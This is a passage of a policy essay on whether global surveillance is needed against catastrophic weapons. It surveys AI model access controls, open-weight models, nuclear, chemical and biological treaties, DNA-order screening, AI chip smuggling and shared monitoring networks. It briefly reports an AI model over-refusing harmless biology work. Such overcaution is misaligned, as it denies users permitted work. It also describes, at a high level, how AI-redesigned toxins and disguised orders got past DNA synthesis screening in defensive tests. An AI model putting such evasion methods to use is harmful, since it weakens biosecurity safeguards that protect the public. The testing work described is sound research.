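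Access to the most capable AI models is another scarce input, and companies can already restrict it. Anthropic found six attempts to use its models for conventional weapons and traced them to users in China, Russia and Yemen. Yemen, which the Houthi movement partly controls, is about as close to an uncovered country as exists today, yet Anthropic, an American company, could still see what users there were asking for and block them. Controls on a scarce input can therefore reach into a country that refuses to take part, without its government's consent. The argument for universal coverage tends to leave this out.

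These controls also sometimes block harmless work and sometimes leave gaps. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by its Fable 5 model by about 85 per cent, because the model had been refusing too much harmless work. The company kept the restrictions on subjects such as virology and toxicology. A week later, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had left those filters off for contractors for 11 months. There is no sign that a contractor misused the gap, but a long lapse at a company that takes the risk seriously is a reason to expect lapses elsewhere.

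A more basic problem is that the scarcity doesn't last. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Once a model is published, nobody can withdraw it or see how people use it, and users can often remove its safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. The gap varies with the measure. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its leading open-weight model scored 46 on an index of general ability, where the best closed model scored 58. Neither comparison measures skill in biology, but restrictions on closed models probably delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months, or perhaps a year or two.

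Releasing models is also a weakest-link problem. If one developer publishes a model that can help people build a pandemic weapon, the rules other developers follow make little difference. But only a handful of countries have developers who can train such a model. An agreement among those countries would be difficult to reach, though far less difficult than continuously surveilling eight billion people. It would have to cover more countries as computing got cheaper.

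### Is there a trend?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he wrote that he had not seen a data series showing that guns, germs, planes or hacking let ever fewer people do ever more damage, although people often make this claim. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, even though an index of weapon lethality rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. The heavier weapons also need large support teams.

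Death tolls since then support Hanson's view, as no attack by a non-state group has killed as many people as those of 11 September 2001. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the history of biological weapons, including Aum's failures with them, shows how hard they are to make and use, and that official exercises often assume attackers would not face these difficulties.

However, the trend in past damage is a poor guide to the harm a sudden invention could do. A chart of deaths from nuclear weapons would have shown zero on 5 August 1945. Bostrom describes a scenario in which a laboratory publishes a result and a blogger works out how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The world might then have hours or days to respond, and people who had waited for a trend before building defences would start only after the attack.

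This shows why the lack of a trend isn't conclusive, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely. Hanson also warns that extreme scenarios are a bad basis for law, because in other equally extreme scenarios stronger government is the disaster. His doubt should lower estimates of the risk, but less for AI-aided biology, where the relevant tools are only a year or two old, than for guns and bombs, which have a long record.

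### Who would want to do it?

Very few people want to destroy civilisation. Most terrorists want territory, revenge or the release of prisoners. Governments can sometimes negotiate with them, and a pandemic would kill their own supporters. The few who want mass death for its own sake probably find it harder to recruit competent partners.

If only one in a thousand of Bostrom's roughly 8,000 potential attackers had the skill and equipment to make a pandemic weapon, eight of them could make one. AI would be dangerous mainly because it would raise that fraction. If the fraction rose to one in a hundred, the number would rise to 80, even if nobody's motives changed.

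Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, a great deal of money, trained scientists and a leader who preached that the end of the world was near, but it failed to make a working biological weapon. A similar group might do better with tools that didn't exist in the 1990s, so it is risky to rely on such groups being incompetent.

If such attackers are rare, decades may pass without an attempt, and governments will find it hard to justify spending money on vaccines and detectors that nobody has needed. The first competent attempt could then come before these defences are ready.

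The number of potential attackers may not be fixed either. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule turns some of its victims into people who would welcome the end of civilisation, and he recommends fighting totalitarianism to reduce the danger. If he is right, a harsh surveillance regime might create some of the attackers it was meant to catch. However, his main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. The idea is plausible, but it needs evidence from real attackers.

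### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes making attacks fail instead of catching everyone who might attempt them. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* calls this "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, with the *d* also standing for decentralised and democratic. He wants to speed up technologies that are more useful for defence than for attack. His examples for pandemics include cleaner indoor air, germ-killing ultraviolet light, testing sewage to detect outbreaks early, and vaccines that researchers can design quickly. Defences against hackers include software mathematically proved to be free of certain flaws.

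A country that filters the air in its schools, offices and trains is safer whatever a holdout does, and its neighbours benefit because fewer infections cross the border. A city with clean air and a stock of good masks would suffer much less than one without them, though it would not be completely safe. The Carnegie Council argues that in biodefence every population remains vulnerable while any one of them is under-defended, which is true of complete safety. But because protection is largely cumulative, the last unwilling state would lose most of its power over the others.

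The main weakness of the programme is timing. Regulators first authorised Covid vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was very fast by earlier standards, but millions of people had died by then. A disease designed to be deadlier and to spread unnoticed at first could do far more damage before a vaccine was ready. Air filters work against unidentified germs, but people have to install them in millions of buildings before an outbreak. Bostrom favours speeding up protective technology, but doubts that it is enough where a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where attack keeps the advantage however far technology advances.

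Global surveillance could also come too late. Bostrom expects a system like his High-tech Panopticon to take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support. If attackers can easily move between countries, the system would give little protection until the last country joined, whereas filtering the air in a single building protects the people inside. To shorten the delay, Bostrom suggests building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off, but he concedes that even this might make oppression more likely.

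Buterin has proposed a fallback in case defence falls behind. In 2025 he suggested that governments might need to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to gain time if AI became too dangerous. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The measure would be severe and worldwide, but it would apply to chips in data centres and would not require people to wear cameras.

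## How control regimes have worked despite holdout states

Governments have tried for decades to control weapons, diseases and dangerous goods while some countries stayed out. Several of these efforts achieved much anyway, so one holdout does not necessarily ruin them. The worst failures often came from member countries that cheated or from private groups that the police in their own countries missed. Bringing in the last unwilling country would have fixed only the failures that holdouts caused.

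### Nuclear weapons since 1963

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Medford Mail Tribune, 1963). More than sixty years later, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which together have about 12,187 warheads.

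The comparison is slightly unfair to Kennedy, who was giving a warning rather than a neutral estimate of what would happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating limits. Even so, about thirty governments have looked into building a nuclear bomb, and most gave up. South Africa built six and dismantled them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Its members, apart from the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967, promise not to acquire one and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built bombs. Pakistan began its programme largely because it feared India, so one holdout encouraged another, but this did not spread through the rest of Asia and the Middle East.

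Iraq cheated after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre in the 1980s while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium in other buildings at the same complex. The inspectors could normally check only what Iraq had declared. They found out how large the programme was after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to let them search almost anywhere. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though each country decides whether to accept it.

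In North Korea, inspectors detected cheating, but this did not stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992 their samples showed that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Years of bargaining followed, including a 1994 deal that froze its plutonium production. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as members may do with three months' notice, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Other governments had known about the danger for more than a decade but were not willing to fight a war over it.

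The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan involved a holdout state, Pakistan, as well as private businessmen and members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that were cheating. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's nuclear programme. He then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, all of which belonged to the treaty when they began buying. A company in Malaysia made parts, a businessman in Dubai arranged shipments, and engineers from several European countries helped. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship carrying parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port, and Libya gave up its programme two months later.

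Pakistan gave Khan a safe base that he probably could not have had in a member state. But most of his suppliers and all three of his known state customers were in countries that had accepted the rules. Better customs checks in Malaysia and Dubai might have stopped him sooner than if Pakistan had signed.

### Iran in late 2026

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, to the weapons-grade level of about 90 per cent.

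The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. The sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair any of the damaged facilities, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The damage is a real setback for any Iranian weapons programme, but the agency's observations don't cover sites that nobody has identified.

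The attacks also ended most of the inspections. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station, and that Iran hasn't said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but can't check. It has also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister has refused access to the bombed sites until the war ends for good, and suggested the request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

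In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. After the board did the same in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed sanctions. This time, as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains, action is unlikely because Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto anything the council proposes. The effect of the same inspectorate can therefore vary greatly with relations among the great powers.

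Iran still belongs to the treaty and says it has not decided to leave. But TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quotes a senior member of parliament saying that withdrawal bills are already drafted. If Iran leaves and builds a bomb, it will, like North Korea, have cheated while still a member. It could also finish the work without outsiders knowing, which was harder while inspectors were counting its uranium.

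### Treaty, alliances, cost and force

Many countries had reasons besides the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build a bomb, although the treaty's defenders sometimes give it all the credit. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan had secret programmes in the 1970s, and the United States made them stop by threatening to withdraw its support. Sweden gave up its plans partly because its armed forces wanted to spend the money on other weapons.

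In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that joining the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty made a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They tried to correct for the fact that countries with no interest in a bomb find it easy to sign, which would make members look well behaved even if the treaty did nothing. Nicholas Miller gives more credit to American threats in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He argues that governments that depended on the United States mostly stopped pursuing weapons once they knew sanctions would follow, so the only ones still trying were those with little to lose from sanctions. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since the treaty gave inspectors a way to detect cheating and gave the United States a rule to enforce.

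In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Jacques Hymans found that successful nuclear weapons programmes begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while successful ones begun later took about 17. Most of the later programmes never produced a bomb. Hymans attributes this more to bad management, especially by rulers who bullied their scientists, than to export controls. But export controls make bad management more damaging, because a badly run laboratory that can't buy a good centrifuge has to make one.

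Force has had mixed results. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded his weapons programme and hid it better, as Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer shows in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. Bombing was possible in both countries, as in Iran, because each programme needed a large building.

### The Soviet germ programme

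The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. Almost every country has joined, but the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. The programme was the largest in history, and tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them for Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

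In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. Foreign governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

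Nobody knows how much weapons development the Biological Weapons Convention prevented. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and other members may have forgone them because they thought such weapons were ineffective. The Soviet programme employed as many people as live in a small city and still stayed mostly hidden, since a factory that grows anthrax can look like one that makes vaccines. It also shows that getting every state to join achieves little if nobody checks whether members comply.

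Other failures involved individuals. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Some scientists still doubt that conclusion. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked in a laboratory that the government was already supposed to be guarding.

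### Aum Shinrikyo and Syria

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, failed to make a biological weapon but did make nerve gas. It released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. It had bought the ingredients through front companies and built a factory meant to produce sarin by the tonne. The gas used in Tokyo was impure, and the attackers spread it by puncturing plastic bags with umbrellas.

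Aum carried out its attacks before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, so they don't show that the treaty failed. But Japan's police could have stopped the second attack, on the subway. In November 1994 government scientists found a chemical trace of sarin in soil near the cult's compound. Four months later the police were still preparing their raid, and Aum attacked partly to disrupt it. Japan had the laws, the laboratories and a good clue, so a foreign holdout had almost nothing to do with the failure.

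Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023. This is probably the largest disarmament success on record, even though Egypt and North Korea have never joined the convention and Israel has signed but not ratified it. The total doesn't include weapons that members hid.

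Syria used chemical weapons both as a holdout from the Chemical Weapons Convention and after joining it. In August 2013 its army fired sarin into Ghouta, near Damascus, killing hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the convention within weeks under a US-Russian deal. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed them by mid-2014.

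The Syrian government hadn't declared all its chemical weapons. In April 2017 it used sarin again, in Khan Shaykhun, and killed more than 80 people. It also dropped chlorine from helicopters. Inspectors couldn't confiscate every chlorine cylinder in Syria because chlorine is used to purify drinking water. In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend counted at least 336 chemical attacks and blamed the government for 98 per cent of them. They found that about nine in ten came after the Ghouta attack.

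Syria carried out many more chemical attacks after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention than before. Losing most of its sarin probably still reduced deaths, because none of the later attacks killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta. After international investigators found the Syrian government responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. Inspectors got real help finding what Bashar al-Assad had hidden only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

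The Islamic State is a better example for people who worry about ungoverned territory. After it seized Mosul in 2014, it used the city's university laboratories to make crude mustard gas. The gas killed few people, though the group had two years, trained chemists and no police to fear.

### Smallpox

In 1967 smallpox was endemic in 31 countries and killed about two million people a year. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign that year, and the last natural case occurred in October 1977, in a hospital cook in Somalia. The campaign had to reach every country, because one remaining outbreak could have spread the disease again, and it did so even though the WHO had no power to make a government take part.

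At first the plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the people in every affected country. Health workers found a cheaper method that worked roughly as follows:

1. Searchers went from house to house with a picture of the rash and asked whether anyone had seen it. Some programmes paid a reward for each new case.
2. When they found a patient, they isolated him, often at home with a guard outside.
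3. They vaccinated his family, his neighbours and anyone else he might have infected.
4. They returned to check that no new cases had appeared.

National health services carried out most of the smallpox eradication campaign, and the WHO supplied advisers, standards and some of the money. The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication in 1958, donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the campaign. The campaign cost about $300 million in total.

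The smallpox eradication campaign sometimes used coercion, which its admirers tend to leave out. In parts of India and Bangladesh in the mid-1970s, vaccinators broke into houses at night and held people down. Some governments also hid outbreaks, as Somalia did in 1976. The WHO couldn't punish Somalia, but it could offer help, and smallpox outbreaks are hard to hide for long because the disease scars people's faces.

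Smallpox was an unusually easy target. It infected only humans, nearly everyone who caught it had a visible rash, and the vaccine gave long protection. No government wanted its own citizens to have the disease, and the virus couldn't deliberately evade searchers. So the campaign is good evidence that the whole world can cooperate on a weakest-link problem without a world police force, but not that the same cooperation would catch someone trying to hide.

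Eradicating smallpox didn't entirely remove the danger either. Soviet scientists kept working on the virus as a weapon while their government was helping to eradicate it. Two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still officially hold the virus. In 2018 a Canadian team reported building the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA fragments for about $100,000.

### DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence against a list of dangerous organisms and confirm who the customer is. A group of the larger companies agreed to do this in 2009 and says its members have about 80 per cent of the world market. A customer rejected by a member can try a company outside the group.

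In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported a test of the system in *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*. With the FBI's knowledge, they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, disguised with simple tricks, from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The customer was a real biosecurity organisation, which may have made the suppliers less suspicious, and using the fragments would still have required the skill to assemble them. But even if every supplier had belonged to the screening group, most of the orders would probably have got through, because the screening itself was weak.

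AI can improve the disguises. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere showed in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They then worked with the software's makers on an update, which caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The toxins existed only on a computer, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

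No one is known to have attacked anybody with a virus built from ordered DNA. This could be because screening deters attackers or because hardly anyone has tried. Screening also depends on customers needing a supplier, which they may no longer do as benchtop DNA printers improve.

### Refrigerators and banks

The Montreal Protocol made it expensive to be a holdout. It banned members from buying ozone-damaging chemicals from non-members and later from selling to them. It also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Once most rich countries had joined, a country that stayed out lost its best customers. Members also set up a fund to pay for poorer countries to stop using the chemicals, after which China and India joined. Every UN member state now belongs, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals.

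The Montreal Protocol's main failures came from private businesses in member states. Smugglers brought large amounts of the refrigerant CFC-12 into the United States in the 1990s. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. China cracked down and emissions fell again. Those few years of cheating slowed the ozone layer's recovery slightly, but there might not be time to correct a similar lapse involving a pandemic virus.

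The Financial Action Task Force, a group of about forty governments and regional bodies, uses similar pressure against money laundering and terrorist financing. It can't fine anyone, but it publishes a "black list" and a milder "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become slower and more suspicious when dealing with them. In 2025 only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar were on the black list.

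In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), Julia Morse found that countries on the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist or grey list changed their laws on terrorist financing faster than others did. Pakistan convicted the militant leader Hafiz Saeed in 2020 while it was trying to get off the grey list. The effect on crime is harder to measure than the changes in law. The United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of criminal money passing through the financial system, and most of that money moved through countries on neither list. North Korea now gets some of its money through theft instead of banks. According to the FBI, its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange in February 2025.

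The black list also encourages surveillance, because governments that want to satisfy the task force have to make banks monitor their customers. Some governments have used the new laws against charities and opposition groups. A regime can therefore extend monitoring to nearly every country by threatening trade, without commanding any police, and still help bad governments suppress their opponents.

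### AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have still moved a great many. They have done so even though the chips look like an ideal target for control, because Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them and a Taiwanese company makes them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 660,000 "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips. This would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and combines two calculations:

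- The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or to the wrong place. It reduces this total for allegations that may be false and then increases it for smuggling that nobody noticed.
- The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one probably sells.

The two estimates are reassuringly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000. But the first depends on a guess that investigators have noticed about a quarter of the smuggling, and that guess is based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade records give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

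Other estimates differ. CNAS (2025), an American research institute, put the number for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips. The consultancy SemiAnalysis believes that restricted Nvidia hardware using more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China in recent years. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to possibly 1.5 million chips or more, but SemiAnalysis gave no chip count, and the conversion depends on which chips they were.

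American prosecutors say that people connected with the server maker Supermicro sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in South-East Asia, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. They allege that the smugglers put substitute servers in place and moved identification labels to fool auditors. An audit that relies on counting servers can miss this kind of substitution.

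Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which is generally legal. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. One of his examples is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many to Chinese firms. When Nvidia checked in late 2025, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

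The controls have had some effect despite these figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding Epoch's central estimate of smuggling brings the share to roughly 8 per cent, while China has about a sixth of the world economy. Part of the gap is China's own choice. The United States began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2025, but Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 have arrived, and Beijing had earlier restricted imports of a weaker chip to help its own chipmakers.

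The controls have probably kept China's supply of chips well below what it would have been without them. They have done less to hold back its AI models, since Chinese companies still publish some of the best open-weight ones. China is both the holdout and the target, so its refusal to cooperate was certain from the start. Most of the leaks the United States might have stopped ran through companies in friendly or neutral countries.

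### Weapons that need no scarce material or large site

Nuclear programmes have been slow, and sometimes stoppable, because they need scarce material and large plants. Inspectors can measure the material, satellites can photograph the plants and, as a last resort, aircraft can bomb them. Chips and ozone-damaging chemicals also come from a limited number of factories. Partial control of goods like these works reasonably well, even against a country that stays outside the regime.

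The Soviet germ factories showed that outsiders need more than a plant's size to distinguish a weapons plant from an ordinary one. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, but a fermenter can produce anthrax, vaccines or yeast.

If a few people could make a weapon in an ordinary laboratory from common materials, a partial regime would have much less evidence to go on and less time to act. A satellite photograph would show only a university or a garage. North Korea's neighbours had more than ten years between the first clear evidence of cheating and the first test, whereas a small team with a working recipe might need only months.

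Existing regimes have also been able to fail several times and still count as successes. Nine states have nuclear weapons, which is a good result by the standards of 1963. But if a regime let nine groups release a pandemic virus, the result would be a disaster even if it had stopped ninety others. Bostrom demands near-perfect prevention for weapons of that kind, and none of the regimes described here has come close to achieving it.

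No control regime has yet faced a weapon that is cheap, easy to hide and capable of killing a large part of humanity, because as far as anyone knows no such weapon exists. The nearest cases were Aum's sarin and the anthrax letters, which each killed fewer than 25 people. They are a reason to doubt that partial control would be enough, and equally to doubt that adding the last few countries would help much, since Aum's attackers lived in Japan and the anthrax attacker, if the FBI was right, worked at a US Army laboratory.

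## Monitoring shared among states

Monitoring can cover the whole world without one authority controlling it. In plural monitoring, independent authorities divide the sensors, the data or the powers among themselves, and some arms-control bodies have worked this way for decades. The designers of such a system have to decide who owns the sensors, who sees the raw data, who judges violations, and who punishes them. An authority with all four powers could invent a violation and act on it before anyone could check. If other governments received the same readings, the authority could still switch a sensor off, but they would notice the gap.

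### The nuclear test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has never taken effect, because 44 named countries must ratify it and nine of them are missing, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organisation in Vienna has built most of its monitoring network anyway. The full design has 16 laboratories and 321 stations:

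- 170 seismic stations measure waves in the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two usually produce different patterns.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans. Water carries sound so well that a few stations are enough.
- 60 infrasound stations detect pressure waves in the air that are too low for people to hear.
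- 80 radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles from the air. Half of them are also meant to measure xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test. Radioactive traces are the only evidence in the network that can prove an explosion was nuclear.

The readings reach governments as follows:

1. The host country owns the station and normally runs it. The station adds a digital signature to its data, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and sends them to Vienna.
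2. Computers in Vienna combine the readings and produce a first list of events within about two hours. Analysts correct it over the following days.
3. Any country that has signed the treaty can get the raw readings as well as the lists.
4. Each government decides for itself what happened.

The organisation never declares a violation, because the treaty leaves the final judgement to its members. An accusation of secret testing could lead to sanctions or war, and governments didn't want officials in Vienna to make it for them. Because the staff issue no verdict, governments also have less reason to bully them.

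The drawback is that unclear cases remain unresolved. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret test in June 2020, which China denied. The organisation said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, and that nobody could establish their cause from its data alone.

North Korea never signed the treaty, but the network detected all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the first, even though it was smaller than a kiloton. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected xenon that matched a leak from the test site. In 2013, governments had the first data before North Korea announced its test, but xenon wasn't detected in Japan until about 55 days after the explosion. No station found radioactive gas after the 2009 test, so governments had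 to rely on the seismic evidence.

Seismic waves cross borders, so the network could monitor North Korea without its consent. It also can't record conversations, no matter who controls it. Few other kinds of monitoring that governments want have both properties.

Host countries can still interfere with their own stations. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists, and several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data within days. Russia said that sharing the data was voluntary. The organisation couldn't turn the stations back on, but everyone could see the outage.

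### Inspectors, neighbours and satellites

The IAEA keeps its data much more private. Its inspectors use their own seals and cameras, and member governments don't normally see the raw results. The director general reports to a board of 35 governments, which votes on whether a country has broken its obligations. No country can veto the board's decisions, but in a serious case the board can only refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

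Secrecy makes it easier for a country to let inspectors into a sensitive plant, but outsiders then have to trust the inspectors, and that trust has not always been deserved. In the 1990s American intelligence used a separate UN inspectorate in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. That inspectorate relied on experts lent by governments, while its successor employed its own staff.

Since the early 1990s, a joint agency of Brazil and Argentina has sent Brazilians to check Argentine nuclear sites and Argentines to check Brazilian ones. Both countries had run secret enrichment programmes under military rule. The inspectors know the technology well and have good reason to look hard. Two friendly governments might still agree to overlook each other's secrets, so the IAEA also inspects the sites.

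States can also watch one another from space without asking permission. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a full test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. The two countries' first agreements on nuclear missiles, in 1972, avoided the dispute over inspections by relying on each side's own satellites, which the other promised not to obstruct. This worked well for missile silos, but it left countries without satellites dependent on what their allies chose to show them.

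The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, gave smaller countries their own source of aerial photographs. Any member could fly an unarmed plane over any part of another's territory at 72 hours' notice. The host could inspect the plane beforehand and put its own staff on board. The cameras could show details as small as about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry, and every member could get copies of the photographs. Members made more than 1,500 flights.

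The treaty lost its two largest members. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad and refused them near the border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States left in November 2020, although its European allies asked it to stay. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass pictures of Russia to the United States, didn't get the assurances it wanted, and left in December 2021. The treaty still exists, but it no longer covers Russia, the country most of its members wanted to watch.

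| System | Who owns the sensors | Who sees the raw data | Who judges | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban network | Host countries | Every signatory | Each government | Governments |
| IAEA | The agency | The agency | Board of 35 governments | Governments and the Security Council |
| Brazil and Argentina | Their joint agency | Their joint agency | Two Brazilian and two Argentine commissioners | The two governments |
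| States' own satellites | Each owner | The owner | The owner | The owner |
| Open Skies | The countries that fly | Every member | Each government | Governments |

None of the international bodies can arrest anybody. But a country with its own satellites holds all four powers, so the protection in that case comes from having several such countries.

### The call for an AI body and the responses

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by 22 leaders. The signatories asked companies to test advanced models before release and let independent experts evaluate them. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when AI systems passed certain levels of ability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of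 frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and doesn't define those levels. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

The American government opposes the idea. President Trump told the United Nations that month that Washington would resist any "globalist scheme of control" on AI, and his science adviser warned the Security Council against a drift towards global governance. Trump and Xi Jinping did agree on a hotline for dangerous AI incidents, but Trump wanted no closer cooperation. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted by The Irish Times. Daley had predicted this attitude a month earlier. Monitoring warns each side about what the other is building, and that warning is more useful to the country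 that is behind.

China says it wants a "consensus-based global governance framework" under the United Nations. Its ambassador also criticised the American effort to build chip supply chains that depend less on China. China can easily hold this position while the United States refuses to negotiate, and nobody knows whether Beijing would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. It does admit IAEA inspectors to civil nuclear sites, where, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*, they work alongside Chinese regulators who are not politically independent.

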